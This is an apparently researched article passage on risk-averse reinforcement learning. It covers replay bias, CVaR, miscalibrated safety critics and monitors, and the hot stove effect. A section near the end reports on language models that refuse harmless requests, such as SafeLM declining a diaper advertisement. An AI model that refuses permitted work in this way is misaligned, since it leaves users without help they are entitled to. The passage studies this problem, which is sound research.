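| Worst case | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Biased replay | −50.5 | −50.05 | −40 |

When accidents become ten times rarer, the first three values shrink about tenfold. The value from biased replay barely changes, because half of its training doesn't depend on how often accidents happen.

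### Where the alternatives failed

Szlak and Shamir ran the unequal-errors rule on both grids. On the first, it avoided the gambles. On the cliff, they tried values of κ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, with ten times as many episodes as their own learner had, and none produced a safe route. Some learners walked along the edge, as in ordinary Q-learning. The others were so pessimistic that they jumped off the cliff at once. Jumping makes sense for a learner that expects to fall whatever it does, since each further step adds a penalty of 1 and only delays the penalty of 12 for falling.

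The worst-case learner was safe on the cliff but took the gambles in the first grid. It assumes the worst possible next state, but each move in that grid has only one possible next state, so it ignored the risk of a bad reward. A version that also assumed the worst reward would have avoided the gambles.

These failures don't show that explicit caution is unreliable in general, because Szlak and Shamir designed both grids and didn't test CVaR. *Optimal Transport-Guided Safety in Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds an explicit risk term to SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning. This learner outperformed the baselines across 50 random seeds on every task, including cliff walking.

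### Is biased replay a good safety tool?

Biased replay is easy to add to a learner that already has a buffer. Designers don't have to rewrite the reward or supply expert knowledge about what is dangerous. They can also make the learner cautious about some actions and leave others alone, whereas a single κ applies to every action. Szlak and Shamir contrast biased replay with penalizing the variance of total reward, which may lead a learner to seek low rewards after a lucky start so that its total stays close to the average.

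They also count the unchanged objective as an advantage. The objective is unchanged in the code, but by their theorem the learner solves a different problem. When *c* is large, each action's immediate reward becomes a weighted average of its true mean and its worst outcome. A designer who wrote that average as the objective could choose the weight directly, which biased replay doesn't allow.

The weight can even change because of something unrelated. Suppose a rarely used coin flip elsewhere in the problem wins or loses 99. Its variance is 9,801 and the road's is 99, so the coin flip gets 99% of the replays. By the theorem's formula, the road's value rises from −50.5 to −1.98, which is now slightly higher than the detour's.

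The choice of loss function also affects the estimated cost. With Huber loss and the usual threshold of 1, a learner that uses replay for 49% of its updates estimates the road's cost at about 1. At 50%, the estimate jumps to about 99 because accidents now make up just over half of its training. With squared loss, the same change raises the estimate only from 49.5 to 50.5.

The published rule also stores every reward the learner has received. A buffer that holds only the last 100 drives often contains no accident, in which case the road's measured variance is zero and the replay rule adds no caution.

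Caution about single moves differs from caution about totals. A learner that took the ±100 gamble 100 times would gain 2,000 on average, with less than a 2% chance of an overall loss. Yet a rule applied to one move at a time can make the learner refuse every gamble. Weighting errors unequally has the same limitation, but CVaR can be applied to the total.

Biased replay effectively alters the transition probabilities, and *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) shows that transforming TD errors does too. But an auditor can read κ from the program, whereas with biased replay they would have to reconstruct the variances, the visit rates and the contents of the buffer. Even κ isn't fully transparent, since *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that it has no formal correspondence to the exponential criterion that control theorists have long used for risk.

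CVaR is easier to interpret but harder to estimate, because the extreme tail contains few samples. Of 1,000 drives, the worst 5% contains 50 and the worst 0.1% contains one. Pérez Mendoza and Godin fit a curve to the larger losses and extrapolate to the extreme ones. They trained neural networks to hedge financial risks, and the networks trained this way had smaller losses in extreme scenarios than those trained with ordinary CVaR. The two groups behaved similarly under normal conditions. The method wouldn't help in the road example, because every accident has a loss of exactly 100 and there is no curve to fit.

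CVaR can also make a learner too cautious, according to *Variance-Averse $n$-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026). But in one of the paper's two test mazes, replacing the average with CVaR raised the success rate from 38% to 54%. The paper's own criterion did even better in that maze.

The best choice under an explicit criterion can also depend on the past. For example, whether the road is an acceptable risk today may depend on how much the learner has already lost this week. In *Risk-averse Total-reward Reinforcement Learning*, Su, Hau and colleagues note that some common risk-averse objectives with discounted rewards require policies that depend on history or at least on time. They give Q-learning algorithms for two objectives that avoid this by using undiscounted total reward.

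Designers who can state their risk preference are usually better off building it into the objective. Biased replay is easier to justify as a quick way to make an existing learner avoid erratic actions, provided that someone then measures how much reward the learner loses as a result.

### Chosen and accidental caution

Designers choose caution deliberately when they decide how much reward they would give up to avoid which losses, and the learner's preferences follow from that decision. Caution can also arise by accident from the sampling, the loss function or the buffer. The two kinds can look identical in the road example, where ordinary prioritized replay with squared loss and the usual starting settings values the accident risk at −3.3, as does uniform replay with κ set to 0.54. They differ if a 1% chance of a jackpot of 100 replaces the accident. The learner with κ at 0.54 then values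 the gamble at 0.3, well below its average of 1, while the prioritized learner values it at 3.3.

One way to tell them apart is to change the scale of the rewards, which shouldn't matter. Dividing every reward by 1,000 doesn't affect the choices of a learner that uses CVaR, or of one that uses unequal errors with squared loss. Under Szlak and Shamir's rule with *c* at 5, it cuts the accident's share of road replays from nearly 100% to 62%. Their learner is designed to be cautious, but how cautious it is depends partly on the reward scale.

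Some recent systems use replay to direct training and a separate mechanism to set the level of caution. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes a driving system whose risk costs are usually near zero, with occasional spikes. It replays transitions with large errors in predicted reward or risk cost, and uses importance weights to offset the resulting bias. Its caution comes from the risk costs. Ju and colleagues train their walking robot's safety critics on batches with a fixed share of unsafe transitions, but the robot's deliberate caution comes from CVaR. Here, CVaR averages the most pessimistic critics in an ensemble, so it guards against errors in the critics but not against chance events in the environment.

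Other systems mix the two. *Dynamic Residual Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Safety-Critical Scenarios Decision-Making* (2025) replays driving experience in proportion to a hand-set risk score. Part of the score measures how close the vehicles are to colliding, which mostly directs training towards dangerous situations. Another part marks dangerous events that happened. If a manoeuvre only sometimes leads to such an event, this part causes the bad outcomes to be replayed more often, which makes the manoeuvre look worse than it is without a correction.

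Accidental caution can also arise without prioritization. *Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) warns that a car drives almost at random early in training and fills the buffer with collisions, which can make its policy overly conservative. To counter this, the paper's method draws half of each batch from collisions and half from safe trips. This limits the influence of the early crashes but keeps collisions at 50% of each batch no matter how well the car later drives.

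## Does oversampling failures make danger estimates miscalibrated?

If half of a safety critic's training examples are collisions, it learns to predict collisions as if half of all trips ended in one. It may become good at telling dangerous situations from safe ones, but its predicted probabilities are far too high for ordinary driving. Prioritized replay can bias estimates of average reward in a similar way. For probabilities, though, a short formula often gives the size of the error and a way to remove it.

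### Correcting for too many failures

Suppose a learner has driven a road 10,000 times and had an accident on 100 of those drives. It was foggy on 60 of the accident drives and 660 of the 9,900 uneventful ones, so the chance of an accident in fog is 60 in 720, or about 8.3%. The designers then train a critic on equal numbers of accident and uneventful drives by including each accident drive 99 times. The training data now contain 5,940 foggy accident drives and 660 foggy uneventful ones, so the critic predicts a 90% chance of an accident in fog.

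That prediction is right for the training data and wrong for the road. It is easiest to convert between the two using odds, the probability of failure divided by the probability of no failure:

$$\text{true odds} = \text{predicted odds} \times \frac{\text{real failure odds}}{\text{training failure odds}}$$

A prediction of 0.9 has odds of 9. The odds of failure are 1/99 on the real road and 1 in the training data, so the true odds are 9 × 1/99 = 1/11, which is a probability of about 0.083. By the same calculation, a prediction of 0.5 corresponds to a true risk of 1%, so an alarm set to go off at 0.5 goes off when the risk reaches the road's average.

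The formula works because repeating every accident equally often leaves fog nine times as common on accident drives as on uneventful ones. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) gives an equivalent formula and states its assumption that only the shares of the classes change, not the examples within each class. Repeating only the worst accidents would violate this assumption, and so might a buffer full of crashes from an earlier, worse version of the policy. Designers also need to know the real failure rate. If it rises to 5% in winter, a prediction of 0.9 means a true risk of 32%.

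Liu tested the correction on SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rare class by interpolating between real ones. SMOTE changes the examples within the class, and the correction didn't help. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, rose from 0.090 to 0.096. Recalibration, which adjusts a model's outputs to match the frequencies in held-out data, reduced it to 0.026. But recalibration needs real failures, and at an accident rate of 1%, even 10,000 held-out drives contain only about 100.

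### How a critic blocks useful actions

Suppose the accident rate in rain is 1.5%. The average penalty is then 1.5 for the road and 2 for the detour, so the learner should take the road. The critic trained on equal shares predicts an accident with probability 0.60, which sets off the alarm, and the learner takes the detour. This adds an average penalty of 0.5 per trip.

The loss can be much larger if a planner treats the prediction as a true probability. It would multiply 0.60 by the accident's penalty of 100, get an expected penalty of 60 for the road, and take any detour with a smaller penalty. The fear penalty described earlier has this weakness because it is proportional to the output of a model trained on equal shares.

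The problem comes as much from the alarm threshold as from the training data. A perfectly calibrated critic predicts a risk of only 8.3% in fog, so with a threshold of 0.5 it would never send the learner on the detour, even though the detour has a much lower expected penalty on foggy days. The right threshold depends on the penalties, which are 2 for the detour and 100 for an accident, so the learner should take the detour when the true risk is above 2%. At that threshold it accepts up to 49 unnecessary detours for each accident it avoids. The equivalent threshold for the critic trained on equal shares is 0.67, and the two critics then lead to identical choices. Inflated probabilities therefore do no harm if the person who sets the threshold knows how inflated they are.

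Overestimated risk can stop a robot altogether. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) describes planners that are overly conservative because their predicted collision risks are often well above the observed frequencies. In the extreme case, known as the freezing robot problem, the robot stays still because the planner rates every path as too dangerous. Ju and colleagues saw a milder effect in their walking robot. When its critic estimated risk over 50 steps instead of 25, the estimates could become too pessimistic in unfamiliar conditions. The system then corrected the robot's actions more often and earned less reward, and sometimes the robot fell more. Neither example involves oversampling, but a critic with inflated probabilities could cause the same behaviour.

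### Calibration measured in medicine

Much of the direct evidence on oversampling and calibration comes from medicine, where predicted risks help doctors decide whom to treat. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict whether a tumour in or near an ovary was malignant. Of the 2,695 patients in the training data, 19% had a malignant tumour. The researchers raised this share to 50% by discarding benign cases, repeating malignant ones, or creating synthetic malignant ones with SMOTE. They tested the models on 674 other patients.

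All the models ranked patients by risk about equally well, but those trained on balanced data greatly overestimated the risk. According to the formula, raising the share of positive cases from 19% to 50% should make the predicted odds 4.2 times too high, and they were 3.7 to 4.5 times too high. The risk estimates from models trained without balancing were about right.

At a threshold of 0.5, balancing raised the share of malignant tumours that the models caught from about 30% to about 70%, but lowered the share of benign tumours they classified correctly from 96% to about 75%. Lowering the original models' threshold to 0.19 had almost the same effect and did not change their predicted probabilities.

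*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on ten clinical datasets with more than 600,000 patients. Balancing generally worsened calibration and didn't improve the ranking of patients. The paper also cites simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which recalibration couldn't fully correct the miscalibration. Liu, however, found that a single recalibration step was enough. It is probably safest to check the result on held-out data each time.

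How much oversampling harms calibration also depends on the model. In Liu's tests on five datasets, repeating examples of the rare class raised the calibration error only from 0.052 to 0.064, much less than the formula would suggest. Liu used ensembles of decision trees, which can fit individual training examples closely. If a model has effectively memorized an example, repeating it won't change much. A large neural network with a small buffer of failures might behave the same way, although its predictions for new situations could then be poor for other reasons.

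Discarding common examples harmed calibration far more. On a dataset with 70 ordinary cases for every rare one, it raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mostly to the size of the remaining training set, about 50 examples, because a model trained on another sample of that size did equally badly. But that sample was also balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size and balance. A model that gave every case a 50% chance of being rare would have an error of about 0.49.

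Researchers often miss this problem because they don't look for it. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) covers 71 empirical studies, none of which reports a measure of calibration.

### Do unsafe buffers maintain calibration?

Ju and colleagues claim the opposite about safety critics. They write that their buffer of unsafe transitions acts as a long-term memory, "helping maintain calibration and reduce false negatives".

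The claim is partly plausible. A critic that has forgotten a danger is also poorly calibrated, because it predicts almost no risk where the risk is real, and the buffer helps prevent this. But the training batches are 80% unsafe, so the odds of failure in them are 4 to 1. If 1% of the robot's states led to a fall, a predicted risk of 50% would correspond to a true risk of about 0.25%.

The distortion also grows as the robot improves. Suppose the share of states that lead to a fall drops from 10% to 0.1% while the batches stay the same. A prediction of 0.5 would then correspond to a true risk of 0.025% instead of 2.7%, so a fixed threshold would become about a hundred times stricter. These figures are rough, because the critic's training loss has other terms and the old falls in the buffer may differ from those the current robot would have.

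Ju and colleagues compared their critic with one based on SafeFall, an earlier method for predicting falls. They pushed the robot at random on flat and uneven ground. They use "false positive" for an unsafe episode that the critic predicted to be safe, which most safety researchers would call a miss.

| | Flat: Ju and colleagues | Flat: SafeFall | Uneven: Ju and colleagues | Uneven: SafeFall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
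| Misses | 8.0% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| False alarms | 7.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Average warning before a fall | 0.60 s | 0.24 s | 0.50 s | 0.34 s |

Ju and colleagues' critic missed fewer falls and gave earlier warnings, but it raised over four times as many false alarms. We would expect this pattern from training on extra failures. However, the two critics also label dangerous states differently, and Ju and colleagues' critic averages the most pessimistic estimates from an ensemble, which alone could explain the extra alarms. The exact percentages may also be unreliable, since the reported accuracy of about 60% for both critics is hard to reconcile with such low error rates.

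The comparison includes no calibration score, so it supports the claim about missed dangers better than the one about calibration. To test calibration directly, researchers could train the same critic with different shares of unsafe examples and compare each version's predictions with how often the robot falls.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) measured calibration in a model that predicts the risk of a robot's candidate actions. Adding a loss term that penalizes miscalibration cut the calibration error by a factor of 3.5 without making the model worse at separating risky actions from safe ones. In simulation, the full system missed 14% of collisions, down from 21%. The study didn't test unsafe buffers, because it changed the loss and not the share of failures.

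Their design also limits the effect of a miscalibrated model. Separate, fixed rules determine which actions the robot may take, and the learned model only ranks the permitted ones. Inflated risk estimates could still make the robot choose a slow, cautious action over a useful one, but they couldn't leave it with no permitted actions.

### Rebalanced safety monitors

A safety monitor warns when a machine is in danger. In *Uncertainty-Guided Label Rebalancing for CPS Safety Monitoring*, Ayotunde, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained the same neural network on original and rebalanced data, with 30 runs per method. One dataset came from 1,498 simulated drone flights, cut into short windows. A window was unsafe if the drone came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle, and only 1.3% of the training windows were unsafe. The second dataset came from a four-legged robot walking through a forest, where 24% of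 the training windows were unsafe because the robot had got stuck.

The table shows how many dangers four of the methods each caught, and how many false alarms they each raised, for every 100 unsafe windows in the test data. These figures are estimates based on the average precision and recall.

| Training data | Drone: caught | Drone: false alarms | Robot: caught | Robot: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
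| Original | 50 | 7 | 67 | 115 |
| Half unsafe, by discarding safe windows | 59 | 76 | 70 | 113 |
| Half unsafe, by adding artificial windows (SMOTE) | 58 | 46 | 61 | 119 |
| Selective relabelling | 81 | 21 | 78 | 113 |

On the drone data, discarding safe windows until the classes were equal caught 9 more dangers but added about 69 false alarms. Rebalancing made less difference on the robot data, where a much larger share of the training windows was already unsafe. The robot's test data contain only 22 unsafe windows, so small differences there mean little.

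Selective relabelling, the method Ayotunde and colleagues propose, did best on both datasets. It relabels as unsafe some of the safe windows in which the machine moved unusually erratically. On the drone data, relabelling about 1,450 windows raised the unsafe share from 1.3% to 3.4%. Many of these windows seem to have been near misses, because the drone's closest distance to an obstacle averaged 1.9 metres in them, compared with 10.9 metres in the windows still labelled safe.

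Relabelling also improved the network's ranking of windows by risk, which doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, so the gain didn't come only from a more sensitive alarm. Discarding safe windows made the ranking slightly worse. About 7% of the drone's test windows were unsafe, over five times the share in training, so a network trained on the original labels would probably have underestimated the risk. Adding a moderate number of unsafe labels moves the training share closer to the test share, which may explain part of the gain.

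Ayotunde and colleagues didn't measure calibration. The class-share correction wouldn't apply to their method because relabelling changes what counts as unsafe. A predicted probability of 0.3 would cover both real violations and erratic near misses. That may be fine for a monitor that only issues warnings, but it would distort the decisions of a planner that weighs the probability against the harm from a collision.

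### A judge that became too harsh

In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) trained a language model to grade how safely chatbots respond in conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching. The model scores each response from 0 to 5 on six scales. One covers the safety of advice, and another, boundary safety, covers whether the chatbot encourages the user to depend on it. The target scores came from three commercial models, which the researchers weighted by how well each seemed to match a psychologist's judgement on each scale.

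About a sixth of the responses were failures, so the researchers included every failure three times in the training data. But 92% of the failures involved advice or boundaries. Tripling them raised the share of boundary failures from 17% to 36% and the share of advice failures from 6% to 13%. The judge then scored too harshly on both the advice and boundary scales. The researchers then repeated only the failures that involved neither advice nor boundaries.

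| | Before training | All failures tripled | Selective oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on composite score | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Agreement on boundary safety | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.735 |
| Agreement on advice safety | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Failures caught | 22% | 37% | 49% |

An agreement of 1 means the judge's scores matched the target exactly. Tripling all failures left the composite score just below the untrained model's, but it badly damaged the two scales whose failures it had multiplied. Selective oversampling raised the composite well above the untrained model's and repaired most of the damage to those scales, although neither quite recovered.

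The harsh judge had become worse at ranking responses as well as miscalibrated. When Keeman and Keeman adjusted its scores after training, they recovered only about 16% of the gap in the composite and caught no additional failures. Such adjustments shift the scores without changing how the responses rank. The class-share correction has the same limit, and its assumption also fails here because the judge learns six scales at once. Repeating a response that scored badly on boundaries also repeats its scores for empathy and the other scales.

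The researchers calculated agreement on all 3,000 responses, including those used for training, so the figures show how well the judge reproduced its target but are weaker evidence of how it would perform on new conversations. The target depends on one psychologist's ratings.

The final judge also has a separate flag for crises, such as a user who may be about to self-harm. It caught 92% of crises and flagged 14% of responses, compared with 12% in the target. Keeman and Keeman accept the extra alarms because each one only requires a human reviewer to take a second look, while a missed crisis could lead to a death. The same rate of false alarms might be intolerable in a robot that stops at every alarm.

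### Language models that refuse harmless requests

Developers often train language models on harmful requests paired with refusals, and some of these models then refuse harmless requests too. Like oversampling in replay, this training changes how often certain cases appear, because harmful requests can be far more common in the safety training data than among real users.

Suppose 1% of real requests are harmful, and a certain phrase is five times as common in harmful requests as in harmless ones. About 5% of real requests with this phrase are harmful. If half of the training requests are harmful, about 83% of training requests with the phrase are harmful. A model that learned from this data and refused whenever harm seemed more likely than not would refuse every real request with the phrase, even though about 95% of them are harmless. Real language models can learn a similar association between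 a phrase and refusal, though they don't apply such a rule explicitly.

Röttger and colleagues built XSTest to test for this problem. It includes 250 safe prompts, some of which resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2024), Bianchi and colleagues found that a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the training data, made a model substantially safer, but too many made it refuse safe requests that looked like unsafe ones.

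Newer models still make this mistake. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes the RefuseWeb dataset, which turns harmful web pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that the resulting model, SafeLM, refused to help with a diaper advertisement because it wouldn't assist with anything about children's products. It also refused to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style. These two examples don't show how often SafeLM makes this mistake or whether the number of refusals in its training data was the cause.

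How often a model refuses harmless requests depends on the wording of the refusals in its training data as well as their number. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates each training response into a statement of refusal and an explanation of why the request is harmful. Training only on the explanations reduced false refusals and rarely made the model less safe. The harmful requests were still in the training data, so their frequency can't fully explain the false refusals. The repeated statement of refusal also contributed, perhaps because it is easy to copy whenever a request looks vaguely dangerous.

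A controlled test of frequency would vary only how often harmful requests appear, keeping the total amount of training, the ordinary examples and the wording of the refusals the same. It would also have to measure both how often the model refuses harmless requests and how often it complies with harmful ones, since a model that refuses fewer harmless requests may be refusing less of everything.

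## Why can learned avoidance outlast the danger?

A learner that avoids the road after an early accident gets no new evidence from driving there that could correct its estimate. The opposite error doesn't last as long, because a learner that underestimates the danger keeps driving there until accidents correct its estimate.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never again jump on a stove, hot or cold. They showed that learning by repeating successful actions is biased against options that at first look worse than they are, and so against risky and unfamiliar ones. To an observer, this bias can easily look like risk aversion.

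### Five trips on the road

With an accident rate of 1%, about 4.9% of learners (1 − 0.99⁵) have an accident in their first five trips. One accident in five trips gives an estimated cost of 100/5 = 20, although the true average is 1. The learner would need another 46 accident-free trips for its estimate to fall below the detour's cost of 2, but it never makes those trips if it always takes the option that looks better. The other 95.1% have seen no accident and estimate the cost at 0, which is too low.

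Suppose a learner takes the road unless the average cost of all its drives there is above 2. A first accident before the fiftieth drive makes it leave, and this happens to 39% of learners. Others leave later, after two or more accidents. The share that never leaves is (1 − 50 × 0.01)/0.99, or 50.5%, by a standard result about random walks. About half of all learners therefore abandon the better route for good because of bad luck, even though they average their experience correctly and don't use replay.

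### When the effect weakens

Occasional visits reduce the bias but don't remove it. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which payoffs vary around a true average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. If the first two samples average +1, the expected average after ten more is 1/6, but if they average −1, the expected average after one more is still −2/3. Across all learners, the mean final estimate is −0.14, and 59% end up with an estimate below zero.

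The bias fades as samples accumulate, but that can take a long time. A learner that tries the road on 5% of mornings needs about 920 mornings to make 46 drives. Denrell also proved that learners who update by Bayes' rule are right on average. But in the standard case with normal distributions, most of them still underestimate an option if they sample it more when it looks good.

Denrell and March found that the effect weakens when a learner adapts slowly, chooses imprecisely or recalls past results unreliably, because such a learner keeps trying options that looked bad. The same traits also make the learner stay longer with options that really are bad.

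The effect also weakens if the learner sees the results of options it didn't choose. A driver who takes the detour but hears every day whether the road was clear keeps getting evidence about the road. Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, tested people who didn't see the results of the options they passed up. In one problem, 42 students chose 400 times between two unmarked buttons. One button always gave 3 points, while the other gave 4 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, an average of 3.2. The students chose the button with the higher average 48% of the time, compared with 63% in an earlier experiment with the same payoffs.

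Fujikawa attributes the lower figure to a stronger hot stove effect. Six students pressed the better button between 1 and 14 times and otherwise avoided it, as we would expect if early zeros had discouraged them. However, the choice rates don't show which outcomes those six saw first. Two other students never pressed the better button, so bad outcomes from it can't explain their choices.

### A thousand replays of five trips

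If the learner replays its five trips a thousand times each, it trains on 5,000 examples, including 1,000 accidents. Its estimate settles at 20, but it has observed the road only five times. With one accident in five trips, the 95% confidence interval for the true accident rate runs from about 0.5% to 72%. A thousand accidents in 5,000 separate trips would narrow that range to between 19% and 21%.

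Exact importance weights can't fix this, because they only restore the buffer's average, which is 20 here. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof note that their corrected version of prioritized replay has the same limit. With squared loss, alpha at 0.6 and beta at 0.4, the estimate would be about 26.5, so most of the error comes from the unlucky sample and the rest from prioritization.

### Outdated priorities and missing states

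In work from 2020 to 2022, Pan and colleagues identified two limitations of prioritized replay that can make a learner depend on a few stored events. One is that priorities become outdated because the learner updates them only for the transitions it draws.

They compared this with an ideal version that recalculates every priority after each update. The first task was to fit a noisy curve that oscillates much faster on one side than the other. Over 50 seeds, the ordinary version did much worse than the ideal one, and worse than uniform sampling. Over 30 seeds, the ideal version also did better in Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill.

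On the road, suppose the learner has replayed four uneventful drives while its estimated penalty was 0. Their errors were zero, so their priority is only the small constant that keeps every transition eligible for sampling, say 0.01. The fifth drive ends in an accident and has a priority of 100. With alpha at 0.6 and beta at 0.4, it accounts for 98% of the draws from the road, and the updates push the estimated penalty towards 87. Redrawing the uneventful drives would correct their priorities, which would take a few batches if the buffer held only these five drives but could take a very long time in a buffer of a million transitions.

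The other limitation is poor coverage, since a learner can't replay states it hasn't stored. When Pan and colleagues cut the curve-fitting data to 400 examples, the ideal version's advantage over uniform sampling shrank considerably. In their gridworld, early buffers contained few states from the right half, where the goal was.

These experiments measured learning speed and accuracy, not avoidance. But avoidance makes coverage worse, because a learner stores no transitions from places it avoids. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* shows this in a DQN that had to cross an island without entering the water. After early failures, its value estimates were low everywhere, and it moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start. A learner that also received each square's distance to the water could distinguish risky squares from safe ones, and learned to reach the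 goal.

Avoidance can even spread to the safe alternative. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) used a maze with a short path that occasionally has a very high cost and a long path with a fixed, acceptable cost. When the high cost was rare enough, a learner that used CVaR (the average of the worst outcomes) took neither path. They think it overestimated the cost of the long path and explored too cautiously to correct the estimate. Their own learner, which explores using optimistic estimates where its predictions are uncertain, found the long path.

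### When the road becomes safer

Suppose 5% of drives on the road end in an accident, so the road's average penalty is 5 and the detour, with a penalty of 2, is the right choice. After the learner has stored 1,000 drives, including 50 accidents, the city rebuilds the junction and the accident rate falls to 0.5%. The road's average penalty is now 0.5. If the buffer keeps every drive, the learner's estimate falls below 2 only after about 2,000 more drives on the road, which would take about 110 years if it tries the road on 5% of mornings.

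An unsafe buffer that never discards accidents makes this worse. If the learner keeps every accident but only its latest 1,000 uneventful drives, the 50 old accidents alone hold the estimate above 4.7, no matter how long the learner drives. Weighting each kept drive to account for discarded ones restores the average over the road's whole history, but most of that history comes from the old junction.

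Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for how much weight old data should have. If we let the size of chance variation differ before and after the change, the best weight is

$$w = \frac{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2/n_{\text{new}}}{M^2 + \sigma_{\text{old}}^2/n_{\text{old}} + \sigma_{\text{new}}^2/n_{\text{new}}}$$

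where *M* is the change in the true average, σ² is the variance of the outcomes and *n* is the number of drives. After ten drives on the rebuilt road, the old drives should have about 19% of the weight, but simple averaging gives them 99%. The learner can't apply the formula directly, because it needs new drives to estimate *M*.

Recent experiments confirm that old transitions can block adaptation. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) trained a DQN to catch a falling ball and reversed its controls after 87,000 steps. With a buffer of 100,000 transitions, the learner regained a score of 0.8 (where 1 is perfect) in only one of 18 runs over the next 87,000 steps. It did so in all 18 runs if Luo emptied the buffer at the switch or reduced its size to 28,672 transitions. With the smaller buffer, recovery took 31,200 steps on average, slightly longer than it would have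 taken for new transitions to replace all the old ones.

Discarding old data doesn't always help, though. Yang and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot that learns a model of its own dynamics. They compared replay from its full history with replay from only its latest 10,000 transitions. The table shows average returns over five seeds.

| Change to the robot | Full history | Latest 10,000 |
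|---|---|---|
| Motors permanently at half strength | 177 | 323 |
| One motor permanently disabled | 232 | 404 |
| Motors alternate between full and half strength | 481 | 290 |
| No change | 936 | 735 |

Whether it helps to keep only recent data also depends on the size of a permanent change. In separate runs, doing so helped when the motors lost 50% of their strength but hurt when they lost 40%. Winter ice resembles the alternating condition, because a learner that discards its data from icy drives every spring has to relearn the danger the next winter.

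Prioritization can give outdated data more influence. In *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025), Duan, Zhang and colleagues explain that once the estimates fit the new conditions, old transitions often have the largest errors, so the learner replays them most. They changed the friction and joint damping of a simulated running robot. After the largest change, prioritized replay had the lowest average reward of five methods, 5,204 compared with 9,856 for their own method. Without a change, all five were within 2% of each other. They didn't include uniform replay in the comparison, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from prioritization.

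These experiments changed the controls or the robot's mechanics, and the learner kept gathering experience under the new conditions. None of them removed a danger while an unsafe buffer kept the old failures. The idea that such a buffer would keep a learner away from a road that has become safe is therefore still a prediction.

Discarding the old failures might not be enough either. If detour drives gradually replace every road drive in the buffer, a learner that stores its values in a table keeps its old estimate for the road, because no remaining data can change it. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) presents a method that deletes old transitions only near newly observed ones, which lets a learner adapt to a local change without forgetting other places. But this method also requires the learner to return to the road.

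### When staying away is sensible

Avoidance can be the right choice even when the evidence for it is weak. If the true accident rate is 1%, the 46 drives that could end the learner's avoidance have a 37% chance of including another accident. If an accident carries a penalty of 100 and the learner can continue afterwards, those drives are worth making, because their average total penalty is 46, compared with 92 for 46 detours. But if an accident destroys the car, saving an average of 1 per trip is far too little to justify a 37% chance of losing it.

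Showing that a danger is rare takes even more trials. To be 95% confident that the accident rate is below 1%, the learner needs 299 drives without an accident. Even if the true rate is 0.1%, there is a 26% chance of an accident during those drives. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) adds that if an agent must never violate a safety constraint, it must never forget safety-critical behaviour. Such an agent should keep avoiding the danger until it can get evidence some other way.

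### Gaining evidence without taking the risk

Pan and colleagues use simulation to address both limitations of prioritized replay. Their learner uses a model of the environment to generate new transitions from states with large current errors, including states it has never visited. With an exact model, it outperformed prioritized replay on four small control tasks. But a model that the learner builds from its five drives would simulate an accident on 20% of drives, reproducing the original error. A simulator built by designers avoids this error only if they know the real accident rate.

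In a supervised trial, a person or a backup controller takes over before an accident. The learner gets real experience of the road but doesn't see what would have happened without the rescue, which it needs to learn. If it records every rescue as an uneventful drive, its estimated harm falls to 0, and it may drive recklessly once the supervisor leaves. Recording every rescue as an accident exaggerates the danger if the supervisor often intervenes unnecessarily.

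Supervisors can also miss risks that build up slowly. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a test problem with a safe road and a more rewarding one that carries a small risk at each of 100 steps. If the risk were 0.01% per step, the total would be about 1%, but a supervisor allowing up to 0.1% per step would never intervene.

Data from other drivers can correct an unlucky start. If another car has had one accident in 100 drives, the combined record is two accidents in 105 drives, and the estimated cost falls from 20 to 1.9, which is just low enough for the learner to take the road again. But the other car may have better brakes, and the records may leave out drivers who had serious accidents. Other people's reports can also have the same bias as the learner's own experience. Denrell points out that bad reviews persist when customers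 avoid the product, because few people buy it and write new ones.

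## Do animals and people replay dangerous events more than others?

A rat that received a shock at one end of a track may avoid that end and so get no new evidence about the danger, but its brain can still represent paths to it. When a rat pauses or sleeps, cells in its hippocampus, a brain region needed for forming memories of places and events, often fire in sequences that represent paths, which is called hippocampal replay. Experiments show that these paths sometimes lead to danger, but they haven't established that replay includes dangerous places more often than surprise or past experience would predict.

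### How researchers detect replay in rats

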